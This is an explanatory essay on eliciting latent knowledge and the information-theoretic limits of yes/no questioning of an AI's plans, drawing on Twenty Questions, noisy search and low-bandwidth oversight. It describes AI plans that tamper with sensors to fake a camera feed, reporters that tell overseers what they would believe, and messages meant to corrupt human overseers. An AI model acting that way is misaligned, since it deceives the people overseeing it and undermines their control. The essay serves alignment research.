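# What yes/no questions can and cannot reveal about the consequences of an AI's plan

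## A truthful AI, a long plan and a yes/no question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. An AI system that predicts the consequences of actions may hold information about those consequences that does not show in its output. The problem is to train the system to report this information when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, and were mainly concerned with whether such training can work. Even if it can, there is a separate question of how much a person can learn about a long and complicated plan from truthful answers that are each a "yes", a "no" or a few words.

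### The SmartVault

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators that combine in complicated ways to stop thieves. The owner can watch the room on camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. The AI considers many possible sequences of actions. For each one, a learned model called the predictor uses the current camera view and the proposed actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video gets the best score from that model.

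A person can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too intricate, so their rating depends on the video alone. A sequence that stops the thief may produce the same video as one in which the thief leaves a fake behind, or one that makes the camera show a false picture. The search favors whatever looks good on video, so it doesn't filter out these bad sequences. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them, but they don't rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat several cameras at once. The owner would also be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

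But the predictor forecast the video correctly. If it forecast that a doctored camera would keep showing a diamond, its internal computation must account for the doctoring. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the AI that shares this computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Before approving a plan, the owner asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the report's illustration, the answer is "yes" for one predicted future and "no" for two others, so the owner can discard those two.

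The owner wants what the report calls a direct translator, a reporter that converts what the predictor represents into the terms of the question. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it answers "yes" whenever a plan fakes the video well enough.

### What a truthful reporter can report

We assume from here on that the reporter is a direct translator and that it answers every question truthfully. This is a large assumption. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback during training contains no errors. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested ways of getting truthful answers out of censored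 Chinese language models. Several of their methods reliably raised the number of truthful responses, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is truthful. We make the assumption anyway because it isolates a separate difficulty. If the reporter never lies and the owner still approves a bad plan, the fault lies in what the owner could ask or in what the predictor represented.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer "truthful" if it matches the facts, and "honest" if it gives the most probable value under the system's own model. The reporter assumed here is honest in their sense. They prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information. Otherwise, an honest reporter can be mistaken.

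In their definition of ELK, Friedl and colleagues describe the environment as a set of named variables linked by cause and effect. Each question is about the value of one variable, and an answer gives a value for it. The formal results apply only to questions that fit this form, such as "Where is the diamond?" Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the AI share the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and they list both assumptions as limitations of their work.

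Because honesty is defined by the most probable value, an honest yes or no also doesn't show how probable that value is. If the predictor gives the diamond a 51 per cent chance of surviving the plan, the honest answer to "Will it survive?" is "yes", the same as at 99.9 per cent. An owner who cares about the difference can ask whether the chance of loss exceeds one in a thousand and get an honest answer, but has to think of asking.

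Another restriction is that the reporter can report only what the predictor represents. Two months after the report appeared, other researchers described a plan for which this matters. The plan first takes over every sensor and makes it show exactly what it would have shown if the AI had done nothing. No later step undoes this. The real diamond then has no effect on what the camera will show, so a predictor whose only task is to forecast the camera can save computation by no longer tracking it. The predictor can reuse the same internal variable for the diamond in the false picture. If asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter then answers "yes", whether or not a thief has taken it. The reporter is translating faithfully, but the predictor contains no fact about the real diamond for it to translate.

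The owner can get around this by asking a better question, "Has anything tampered with the sensors?" The predictor should answer "yes", because it can take the shortcut only because it represents the false feed and the fact that the feed will last. But suppose the plan builds a second AI, more capable than the predictor. The predictor cannot work out what the second AI will do, but it can work out that the camera picture will stay the same, much as a club player can foresee losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing a single move. Such a predictor might represent nothing about tampering, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. A revealing question exists in both cases, but each is less directly about the diamond than the one before.

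These cases do not prove that the approach fails. Nobody has shown that predictors are likely to take such shortcuts, and in both cases the owner still had useful questions to ask. Arguably, an AI also cannot exploit a fact that it does not represent. This argument is good if the part of the AI that chooses plans shares its internal computation with the part that the reporter reads. It is weaker if the two are separate, because the planner may then have picked a plan for reasons that the predictor never computes. To avoid this difficulty, we assume the favourable case, in which the two parts share their computation and the predictor tracks the physical world as well as the sensor readings.

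### Why one question is enough for the diamond

Christiano and colleagues point out that an owner who hears "no" can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering happened. This holds whether the plan has five steps or five million, which makes the approach attractive for plans that no human can follow.

The question works because the vault has several features that other cases may lack. The owner cares about one outcome, the loss of the diamond, and knew this before seeing any plan, so the question was ready. Its words are clear. The predictor may well represent the world quite differently from the owner, for instance by recording what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks of places such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". But the reporter only has to find the diamond's coordinates and check which of the owner's places contains them. The question also concerns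 the end of the plan, and the owner loses nothing if the actuators lift the diamond onto the roof for an hour and then put it back.

Under these conditions, the owner can tell from a single truthful answer whether to accept or refuse a plan. The owner also loses little by refusing, since the AI can offer others.

### The water plan

Suppose that an AI with an equally truthful reporter proposes to rebuild the water supply of a region of 10 million people. The plan takes ten years and has 100 steps, which include building reservoirs, drilling wells, replacing old mains, changing the chemicals at treatment works, setting new tariffs, limiting how much water farms may draw from the rivers, and moving villages off land that the reservoirs will flood. The officials who must approve the plan cannot trace how all these steps affect one another, but they can ask the reporter yes/no questions.

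The closest match to the diamond question would be "Will every household have safe tap water at the end of year ten?" If the answer is "yes", the officials have learned something important, but they are still far from ready to decide, because the answer covers only one of the many outcomes that people in the region care about. A plan could provide safe tap water by tripling water bills, ruining the farms in one valley, or putting the region deep in debt.

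They can ask about the rest, but only the consequences they think of. Pumping from deep wells can make the land above them sink, which a hydrologist would probably ask about but a finance official probably would not. If the plan comes from a system more capable than any of its human reviewers, some consequences will occur to none of them. For their own purposes, Christiano and colleagues are content for important events to lie beyond human understanding, where people have "no way to ask about them at all". The owner of the diamond can accept that too, provided the diamond stays where it is. It is much harder to accept for a region's water supply, because an event that nobody understood in advance may be the one that matters most to the people living there.

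Short yes/no questions such as "Is this a good plan?" or "Would we object to anything in it if we understood it?" cover everything, but neither points to a definite fact as the diamond question does. Christiano and colleagues consider asking "How good are the consequences of action A?" and place it well outside the kind of question they hope to make an AI answer. They aim for narrow elicitation, which means getting truthful answers only to questions that are unambiguous in terms humans already understand.

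Much of what the officials want to know fails that test. They can make "safe" precise by writing a legal limit for each contaminant into the question, but "harm" and "consent" are harder to make precise. Does the plan harm a farmer who loses a fiftieth of her water and receives compensation she thinks is slightly too low? Has a village consented to move if just over half of its adults voted for it? The reporter could supply every fact about the farmer and the village without settling either question.

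Christiano and colleagues reply that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. They argue that if things are going well, whether people are alive and healthy is not a borderline matter, and once it becomes one, something has already gone wrong. People can leave the harder judgements to later, wiser versions of themselves through a chain of delegation. This is a strong argument about catastrophe, but the harm from the water plan would mostly fall short of that. The plan could leave all 10 million people alive and healthy and still be one the region would have rejected.

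The two cases also differ in timing. The diamond's owner was no worse off for its hour on the roof, but the ten years of building are a large part of what the plan does to the people of the region. From the state of the taps at the end of year ten, the officials can't tell what happens in other years. One city might spend three weeks of year four queuing at tanker lorries, and the aquifer that the whole scheme depends on might run dry in year twenty-five.

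### What one answer gives

Bits measure how much a "yes" or a "no" tells the officials. Suppose they know that exactly one of eight pumping stations will fail under the plan, and that each is equally likely to fail. If they ask whether the failing station is among the first four, either answer leaves four candidates. A second question of the same kind leaves two, and a third leaves one. A bit is the information in one answer that halves the set of equally likely possibilities, so finding the station takes three bits. In general, picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, first published in 1948, Shannon (1957) credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey and gives the example of a relay, which can store one bit because it has two stable positions.

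The first limit on what the officials can learn is that a yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and less if the person asking could already have guessed it. If each of the 100 steps may be acceptable or unacceptable, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If all are equally likely, an answer that carries a full bit removes half of them. The officials do not need the whole pattern, just as the diamond's owner did not need to know the position of every actuator. Whether a few well-chosen questions are enough depends on how much of the pattern they need.

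The second limit would remain even if the officials could ask unlimited questions. It comes from the predicate, the property a question is about, such as "is harmed" or "has consented". In a borderline case, it is unclear whether the predicate applies even when the facts are known. The officials can learn more about the farmer's water and her compensation from further answers without learning where harm begins.

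The third limit concerns how the steps combine. The officials might go through the plan in order, ask whether each step would be acceptable if it were the only one, and get a truthful "yes" 100 times, yet the plan may still be bad. Forty new wells might each lower the water table too little for anyone to notice, but together drain a wetland. Two steps might also together cause damage that neither would cause alone. Questions about single steps will not reveal such effects, and a question about the whole plan will reveal them only if someone thinks to ask about that outcome.

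## Twenty Questions: the most that a number of answers can tell

In the parlour game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the others have 20 questions to work out what it is. The first player must answer each one truthfully with "yes" or "no". Officials who question the reporter about the water plan are in much the same position as the guessers, so the arithmetic of the game also limits how much the officials can learn.

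### Counting the possible replies

One question has two possible answers, and each further question doubles the number of possible answer sequences, so k questions can produce 2ᵏ different sequences. If two objects lead to the same sequence, the guessers cannot tell them apart. So k answers separate at most 2ᵏ possibilities, and 20 answers separate at most 1,048,576.

No choice of questions gets around this limit, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The possible games form a tree that splits in two at each answer, so it has at most 2²⁰ branches after 20 answers.

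Guessers learn the most they can from a given number of answers if every question halves the remaining possibilities. By one account, Polish television dropped its version of the game after two mathematicians on the panel began to do this by asking about the word's alphabetical position. They could find almost any word in fewer than 20 questions without asking anything about its meaning.

Hungarians call the game Barkochba, after Simon bar Kokhba, who led a Jewish revolt against Rome in the second century. In the story behind the name, the Romans cut out a spy's tongue, so when he reached Bar Kokhba's camp he could only nod or shake his head. Like the officials, Bar Kokhba had a truthful, well-informed witness but could learn only what he thought to ask about.

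### How much one answer carries

Counting sequences treats all answers alike, but the officials can often guess an answer before they hear it. To allow for this, an answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. An answer with probability one half carries one bit, and an answer that was certain in advance carries none. The average over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability, is the entropy, the central quantity in Shannon's theory. If "yes" has probability p, the entropy of the answer is

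H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

A yes/no answer carries an average of one bit of information when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and less in every other case. If the officials are already 90 per cent sure of the answer, the average is 0.47 bits, and if they are 99 per cent sure, it is 0.08 bits. The one-bit limit applies only to the average, so a single surprising answer can carry much more.

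Suppose that one plan in 1,000 contains a serious design defect, and the officials ask whether the water plan has one. The answer "no defect" has probability 0.999 and carries 0.0014 bits, while "defect" carries almost 10 bits. The average is 0.999 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.011 bits, so the officials would have to ask the question for roughly 88 such plans to get as much information as they would from one question whose two answers are equally likely.

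Officials should still ask whether a plan is defective. If a defect would cost the region $5 billion, and replacing a defective plan with an equally good one would cost $10 million, officials who accept plans without asking lose $5 million per plan on average. Those who ask lose $10,000 on average, because they pay for a replacement once in 1,000 plans. The answer is worth nearly $5 million to them, although it carries hardly any information. If they asked whether the number of valves in the plan is even, they would receive a full bit and have no use for it. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

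### Naming everything the water plan will do

Suppose the water plan has 100 possible consequences that matter to somebody, such as a certain river falling below its summer minimum or bills in a certain town doubling. Assume for now that each has a 50% chance of happening, independent of the others. The plan then has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes, and the officials want to identify the one that will happen from 20 yes/no answers.

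However they choose their questions, there are at most 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, and they can name one outcome for each. So they can correctly name at most 2²⁰ different outcomes. Each has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so their chance of being right is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. This is about a million times better than a blind guess, but still negligible. To have an even chance of naming the outcome, they would need 99 questions.

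Getting all 100 consequences right is a demanding standard, and the officials might settle for most of them. If they ask about 20 consequences one at a time and guess the other 80, they will be right about 60 on average. They can do better by sorting the 100 into groups of five and asking of each group, "Will at least three of these happen?" If the answer is "yes", they guess that all five will happen, and otherwise they guess that none will. This gets 69 right on average with the same number of questions, although they can no longer be certain of any one consequence.

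Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s, is a more general way to bound the chance of error. Let X be the true outcome, one of N possibilities, let Y be the answers, and let e be the probability that a guess based on Y is wrong. Then

H(X | Y) ≤ H(e) + e log₂(N − 1).

The left side is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the answers. The right side is an upper bound on the information needed to remove that uncertainty in two stages. Learning whether the guess was wrong takes at most H(e) bits, and if it was wrong, finding the true outcome among the other N − 1 takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits.

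The officials start with 100 bits of uncertainty about the water plan, and 20 answers remove at most 20, so at least 80 remain. H(e) is never more than 1 and log₂(N − 1) is just under 100, so e, their chance of being wrong, must be at least 0.79. This shows only that their chance of being right is at most 21 per cent, whereas the simple count already showed that it is below one in 10²⁴.

The bound is so weak here because it uses only the average remaining uncertainty. An average of 80 bits could also come from a source that reveals the whole outcome one time in five and nothing the other four times. Twenty yes/no answers can't do this because they can never convey 100 bits, but the average alone doesn't rule it out. Fano's inequality is more useful when some answers may be wrong and counting the possible sequences of answers is no longer enough to find the limit.

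### Wrong and misheard answers

The reporter is truthful, so a false answer in the officials' notes will usually be due to human error. A clerk might write "no" for "yes", or an official might ask about the eastern aquifer and think the answer was about the western one.

Mathematicians have studied this situation as the Rényi–Ulam game. Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, traces it to two apparently independent proposals. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which some percentage of the answers are wrong because the person answering "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". Stanisław Ulam later asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the answerer may lie once or twice. Most later literature uses "lie" and "error" interchangeably, though Pelc thinks "error" usually fits practical cases better.

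If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough to identify one number among a million. If one answer may be false, the guesser needs 25. With n questions, each number can produce n + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no error and one for each place where the error might fall. No two numbers may share a sequence, so a million times n + 1 must be no more than 2ⁿ, the number of possible sequences. With 24 questions, the numbers would need 25 million sequences, but only about 16.8 million exist. With 25, they need 26 million, and about 33.6 million exist.

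This count shows that 25 questions are necessary, and Pelc had earlier proved that they are also sufficient. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) contains a shorter proof that works for many search sizes, including a million. The guesser can give each number a code of 20 binary digits and ask for each digit in turn. One candidate then agrees with all the answers and 20 others disagree with exactly one, and five more questions can settle which of the 21 is right. Asking every question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, could take 41 questions.

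Each further error adds three or four questions. According to Pelc's survey, the guesser needs 29 questions if two answers may be false and 33 if three may be. For nine or more errors, the number is 26 plus three per error. If the clerk sometimes answers "no" when the truth is "yes", but never the reverse, the guesser needs slightly fewer questions, 23 or 24 for 2²⁰ items with one such error.

Misunderstandings often persist, however. An official who has the wrong aquifer in mind will misunderstand a repeated question in the same way. Pelc studied a version of the game for such errors, in which the guesser may not repeat a question or ask its exact opposite. With one error and more than three items, this rule does not increase the number of questions the guesser needs, if each question can depend on the earlier answers. The officials can therefore protect themselves by asking different questions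 whose answers must be consistent with each other.

So far the number of errors has had a fixed limit. If each answer instead has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the relevant quantity is channel capacity, the most information, in bits per use, that a noisy or restricted line of communication can carry. For yes/no answers it is

C = 1 − H(p).

If one answer in ten is wrong, C is 0.53 bits. A tenth of the answers can destroy almost half of the information because the officials do not know which answers are wrong. If the wrong answers were marked, the officials could discard them and keep 0.9 bits per answer.

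At this error rate, 20 answers carry at most 10.6 bits, and determining the 100 evenly balanced consequences of the water plan would take about 188 answers instead of 100. Rényi showed that even questions chosen at random come close to the limit in a large search. To find one item among M with any fixed level of confidence short of certainty, the guesser needs about (log₂ M)/(1 − H(p)) random questions, or roughly 38 for a million items and 10 per cent errors. The formula becomes exact only as M grows very large, so a real search of this size would need somewhat more.

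Repeating every question is a much weaker defence. If the officials asked each of 20 questions three times and took the majority answer, they would need 60 questions and have only a 57 per cent chance of getting all 20 answers right.

Random mistakes also do far less harm than deliberate ones. In principle, the guesser can cope with any rate of random error below one half. But if an opponent can choose which answers to falsify, up to a fixed share of the total, Pelc reports that the search becomes impossible for any set of five or more items once that share reaches a third. The officials face the milder problem, because the reporter is truthful and the clerks do not choose their mistakes to mislead.

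### Answers with more than two options

An answer chosen from m options carries at most log₂ m bits, and k such answers distinguish at most mᵏ possibilities. A choice of four carries up to two bits, and a decimal digit up to about 3.3. Shannon gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which can carry five bits. Twenty such symbols can carry 100 bits, which is exactly enough to identify the outcome of the water plan if its 100 consequences are independent and each is as likely to happen as not. The officials would divide the consequences into 20 groups of five and ask which of the 32 possible patterns will occur in each group.

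The officials would learn no more this way than from five yes/no questions about each group. The longer answers require fewer exchanges, which matters if the officials have time for only 20. The number of different replies they could receive still limits how much they can learn.

Finer answers can also show how likely something is, which an honest "yes" does not. The officials could ask the reporter to put the chance that a dam will leak into one of four bands: below 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent, or above 10 per cent. The answer could carry two bits on average, but it carries only 0.6 if the officials expect the four answers 90, 6, 3 and 1 per cent of the time. Even then, they no longer have to guess which threshold to ask about.

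### Choosing each question in the light of the last answer

People who play Twenty Questions wait for each answer before they think of the next question. Pelc points out that waiting does not reduce the number of questions needed in the worst case, as long as all answers are correct and any yes/no question is allowed. The guesser can write the possible numbers in binary and ask for all the digits of the chosen number at once.

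The advantage of waiting for each answer appears when the guesser can use only certain kinds of question. Suppose the officials want to know in which of 16 years the main aquifer will first fall below a safe level, and they ask only questions of the form "Will it happen before year nine?" If they wait for each answer, they can halve the range every time and need four questions. If they must submit all their questions beforehand, they need 15, because only a question about the boundary between two neighbouring years can tell them apart. Four fixed questions would be enough if they asked about sets of years, such as whether the year is even-numbered, but people rarely ask questions like that. With more complicated outcomes, the sets would soon become too intricate to state.

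Waiting for each answer also saves questions when some possibilities are more likely than others. Suppose a pumping station will fail from one of four causes, with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. Two fixed questions always identify the cause. If the officials instead ask about the most likely cause first and stop when they hear "yes", they need one question half of the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75, which is also the entropy of the four causes. No method of asking yes/no questions can average fewer questions than the entropy, and a good one comes within one question of it.

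Economists meet a similar problem when they ask people what a public good is worth to them. The answer to a question such as "Would you vote for this programme if it cost you $60 a year?" shows only whether the most a person would pay is at least $60. In *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991) compared asking one such question with asking two in sequence.

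*Willingness to Pay to Protect Wetlands and Reduce Wildlife Contamination* (Loomis, Hanemann and colleagues, 1991) describes a survey of Californians about wetlands and wildlife in the San Joaquin Valley. The researchers contacted 1,573 households and completed 803 interviews. Interviewers asked people whether they would vote for a programme that cost them a given amount in extra taxes each year. Those who said yes were then asked about a cost roughly twice as high, and those who said no about one roughly half as high. Someone who accepts $60 and refuses $120 has a limit between the two. Depending on the programme and the group of residents, between 33 and 49 per cent of people gave one "yes" and one "no", which set both a lower and an upper bound on the most they would pay.

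Hanemann and colleagues proved that the two-question method gives more precise estimates in large samples, and called the gain in their own sample potentially "very substantial". In their survey data, confidence intervals based on the first answer alone were 2.5 to 12 times as wide as those based on both. Asking twice as many people a single question would normally be expected to narrow the intervals by a factor of only 1.4. The second question helped much more because the researchers used the first answer to choose it.

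Part of the gain probably reflects a weak starting point. The first amounts covered a rather narrow range, and in half of the analyses that used only the first answer, the researchers could not detect that a higher cost made people less willing to pay. The estimates from two answers were also lower overall, about 80 per cent of those from one. Strazzera and Calia (1999), in *Bias and Efficiency of Single vs Double Bound Models for Contingent Valuation*, simulated both methods and found no relevant differences in their point estimates, which suggests that the second question may not distort the result.

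A survey estimates an average over many people, but the officials can use the same method to ask about a single plan. To find out how far bills will rise, they might first ask whether the rise will be more than 20 per cent, then ask about 40 per cent if the answer is "yes" or 10 per cent if it is "no".

### Consequences that go together, and those that do not matter

The 2⁻⁸⁰ figure is correct only if the 100 consequences are independent and each is as likely as not, and no real plan is like that. Bills, debts and construction delays tend to rise together, and a dry year affects every river in the region. Shannon made the same point about English, where E is more common than Q and TH is more common than XP. A telegraph company can use these patterns to send messages with fewer signals.

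The reduction can be large. Suppose the first of the 100 consequences is equally likely to happen or not, and each later one has a 90% chance of matching the one before it. The entropy of the whole pattern then falls from 100 bits to 47.

It falls much further if most of the consequences are unlikely. Suppose there are 100 independent misfortunes, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening. The entropy is then only about 8 bits. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens and a 98 per cent chance that no more than three do. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, only 166,751 have three misfortunes or fewer. That is fewer than 2¹⁸, so 18 well-chosen questions are enough to identify the exact pattern with a probability of 98 per cent.

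This is a strong objection to measuring how hard a plan is to question by its size, but it assumes that the officials' probabilities are about right. For example, officials who believe that high bills always come with high debt may ask about the debt, hear that it will stay low, and never ask about the bills.

Most of the pattern is also irrelevant to whether they should approve the plan. If the officials would refuse the water plan over any of the 100 misfortunes, they can ask, "Will any of these happen?" A "no" rules out all 100, and they can decide based on that one property without learning the rest of the plan, as the owner of the diamond did.

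The officials need many more answers if they want to do something about the harm. Suppose the plan will leave 100,000 of the region's 10 million people without water for a week, and the officials want to send tankers to the right homes. They can learn whether anyone will be cut off from one answer, and the exact number of people from about 20 more. But if every group of 100,000 people is equally likely to be affected, finding out which group it is takes about 808,000 bits. Water fails by district, though. If the region has 1,000 districts of equal size and exactly ten will lose their supply, the officials need only 78 bits, which they could get from 78 yes/no answers or from ten short answers that each name a district.

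All these figures are for possibilities that the officials have already listed. If nobody has thought of sinking land, a truthful "no" to "Will any of these 100 things happen?" does not rule it out. But sinking land usually cracks water mains, so if cracked mains are on the list, the "no" also makes sinking land much less likely. The answer does not help with an unlisted consequence that affects nothing on the list.

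## Short messages to an overseer and one-bit verdicts back

A one-bit answer tells the officials little, but short answers may be safer. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, has proposed restricting what a human supervisor reads, because some messages might corrupt the reader. People also send bits to an AI when they approve or reject its proposals and it learns from their verdicts. There are rough estimates of how many bits a person can safely receive, and of how many an AI needs from people before it proposes plans they would want.

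### Why a supervisor might read less

Christiano's proposal is part of a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. A human overseer works on a difficult task with a team of AI assistants, each handling part of it. Developers then train a new AI to do what the overseer and assistants did together, and copies of this AI become the assistants in the next round. If the method works, each round produces a more capable system that still acts as the overseer would want.

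The method could fail if some input turned the overseer against the project. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, mentions misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as possible examples. Consulting more people is a poor defence. A clerk's random slips do limited harm, because other answers can expose them. But if ten officials read an argument that would persuade any of them to sabotage the project, all ten will turn against it. A corrupted member of the team can also pass the message on.

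Using a truthful reporter reduces this danger because the reporter cannot invent evidence, but it can still mislead by selecting true statements or make a threat that is true. Limiting it to a "yes" or "no" answer to a question the officials wrote themselves leaves very little room for either, though the officials also learn less.

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a small, fixed set, whether the message is the original question or a reply from an assistant. The overseer can still pass other material to the assistants without looking at it.

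### Measuring how complicated a question is

To say which messages are simple enough to be safe, Christiano needs a measure of complexity. He imagines a person who picks questions at random, by any method that is not malicious, and writes μ(Q) for the probability that this person picks question Q. The complexity of the question is then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, so a question that would come up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits. Length matters less than how easily someone would think of the question. "Will the new dam leak?" is simple, while a page of argument tailored to one reader's weaknesses is extremely complex.

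Christiano hopes that all sufficiently simple questions are safe, and that a team can break every harder question into simpler ones. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40 bits, and the team can split everything above 25 bits into pieces below 25. Then no member of the team reads the attack. The team is harder to attack than any of its members, and a team of such teams should be even harder to attack.

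Splitting a question does not automatically make it simpler. Christiano's argument that it often will relies on one way of picking questions at random, which is to pick a question and then pick one of its subquestions. If the imaginary person does this half the time, and each question has 16 subquestions, then a subquestion Q′ has a probability of at least

μ(Q′) ≥ (1/32) × Σ μ(Qᵢ),

where the sum covers all the questions Qᵢ that lead to it. Suppose that 100 equally likely questions about the water plan, on bills, pressure, drought and so on, all lead to "How much water does this main lose?" The subquestion is then at least three times as likely as any one of them, which makes it about 1.6 bits simpler. If only one question leads to it, the formula does not guarantee that it is simpler at all. With 16 subquestions, each has to discard about five bits of information about the question it came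 from.

Christiano does not think this is the right definition and expects somebody to find a better one. Even then, the team would need to know how to split each question, and subquestions that look innocent on their own can still lead to a harmful result.

### From 10⁸ to 10³⁰ messages

Christiano would feel fairly safe if the overseer could receive only 10⁸ different messages (about 27 bits) and fairly unsafe if the number were 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He does not know where between the two the attacks would begin. Saunders converts these limits into pixels, letters and words, and the table adds the equivalent number of yes/no answers.

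| Form of message | Length that gives about 10⁸ messages | Length that gives about 10³⁰ messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 26 | 99 |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The figures for typical English imply about 2.6 bits a word, which seems low. A writer who can choose any of 10,000 words at each point uses 13.3 bits a word, so an unusual sentence would reach either limit in far fewer words than an ordinary one.

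Even the larger number is small for anyone who wants to understand a long plan. A message with a one-bit verdict on each of the water plan's 100 steps is slightly longer than the length Christiano considers unsafe, but the answers from a game of Twenty Questions are well inside the safe range. However, an official who remembers 100 separate yes/no answers has in effect read a 100-bit message, so the limit has to apply to everything one person reads about the plan. Different people, or fresh copies of an AI, would have to handle the rest.

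The lower figure comes from an estimate of how many messages people could test. A person looking at a new random question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would test about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would test two million. Christiano guesses that a deliberate search would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If he is right, ten people could do the equivalent of 10⁸ random tests in between a few weeks and five years, but 10³⁰ would take them at least 5 × 10²⁰ years. The two figures therefore distinguish a feasible amount of testing from an infeasible one, and they are weak evidence about how long a message must be to corrupt a careful reader.

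Random testing can also miss a rare attack. If there are 10⁸ equally likely messages and the testers draw 10⁸ at random, they will miss about 37 per cent of the possible messages because others come up more than once. With a fixed list, they can test every message.

### Replacing the overseer with a lookup table

If people can test every message, they can also write down how the overseer responds to each one. Saunders points out that the resulting table could replace the overseer. 500 people, each handling 200,000 messages a year, could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in a year. Anyone who doubts that a computer could do a task by consulting this table as many times as necessary should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

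This is a demanding test, but a small table can do more than one might expect. To add two numbers by hand, a child only needs to know what to write and what to carry for each pair of digits, with or without a one carried from the previous column. A table of these 200 cases is enough to add numbers of any length, because someone discovered how to break addition into steps that each fit in the table.

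Nobody has a comparable method for judging a water plan. With a high-bandwidth overseer, the team could summarize the main considerations and let a sensible person decide, even if she couldn't explain how she decided. With a low-bandwidth overseer, Saunders argues, people would have to work out the method explicitly beforehand, even for difficult philosophical questions.

Some skills, such as translation, would suffer. A translator usually needs the whole sentence, since the right word at the start may depend on the end. If each team member sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse, and if the fragments are small enough, the team may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano thinks this loss could be tolerable if the team can still learn to use outside sources safely, including the work of human translators who see whole sentences.

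Wei Dai, whose comments on Christiano's proposals influenced Saunders, objects that a system built this way would not reason as a person does. People have implicit knowledge that they can use only when they see the whole task, and some of that knowledge may not break into pieces. A hydrologist looking at a map of the proposed wells may sense that they are too close together for that kind of rock, but a 100-bit message would show her only about 25 pixels of the map.

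Christiano replied with the example of recognising what is in a picture, which people seem to do all at once. He had tried a game in which two debaters narrow their disagreement about an image to a single pixel, and after three rounds he believed an honest debater could win quite easily. The process is nothing like human vision, but it could reach the right answer. The reply works well for images because everything in a picture depends on its pixels. It is less clear that it works for the hydrologist, whose judgement may depend on hundreds of past projects that she could not list. In that case, there would be no chain of small claims to check.

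Saunders became "more nervous" about Christiano's approach after realising it was meant for low-bandwidth overseers. The high-bandwidth version looks easier to build, but it leaves the overseers open to attack, and the risk grows with the number of copies that read the material. A reasonable compromise may be for the officials to read widely from sources the AI did not write and accept only short answers from the AI itself.

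### What a verdict teaches

When the officials approve or reject a plan, they send the AI one bit, from which it learns about human values. They learn about the plan from the bits sent to them. If they reject 1,000 versions of the water plan, the AI may get much better at proposing plans they will accept, but they learn nothing new from their own verdicts about what the next version will do. If they approve a plan without knowing that it will make the land sink, the AI learns what they accept when they don't know about the sinking.

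Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt), a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Habryka (habryka), who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued there in 2022 or slightly earlier about how many verdicts an AI would need. Steinhardt's side of the exchange is available on the forum in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*.

Steinhardt claimed that it matters little whether good plans make up 1 per cent of all plans or 0.00000001 per cent. Picking out a good one takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second, and he saw no clear difference in kind between the two. If people can tell good plans from bad ones, developers can train a neural network to imitate those judgements and then train the AI to produce plans that the network scores highly.

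Habryka asked how this could work if judging a plan means thinking about its consequences for 10 hours. He objected that people would have to examine 10⁸ plans to get even one approval, which would take around 100,000 years. Habryka seems to have overlooked the percentage sign in Steinhardt's figure. One plan in 10⁸ corresponds to 27 bits, whereas Steinhardt's 0.00000001 per cent is one plan in 10¹⁰, which does give 33 bits. The correction strengthens Habryka's objection by raising the time to about 11 million years.

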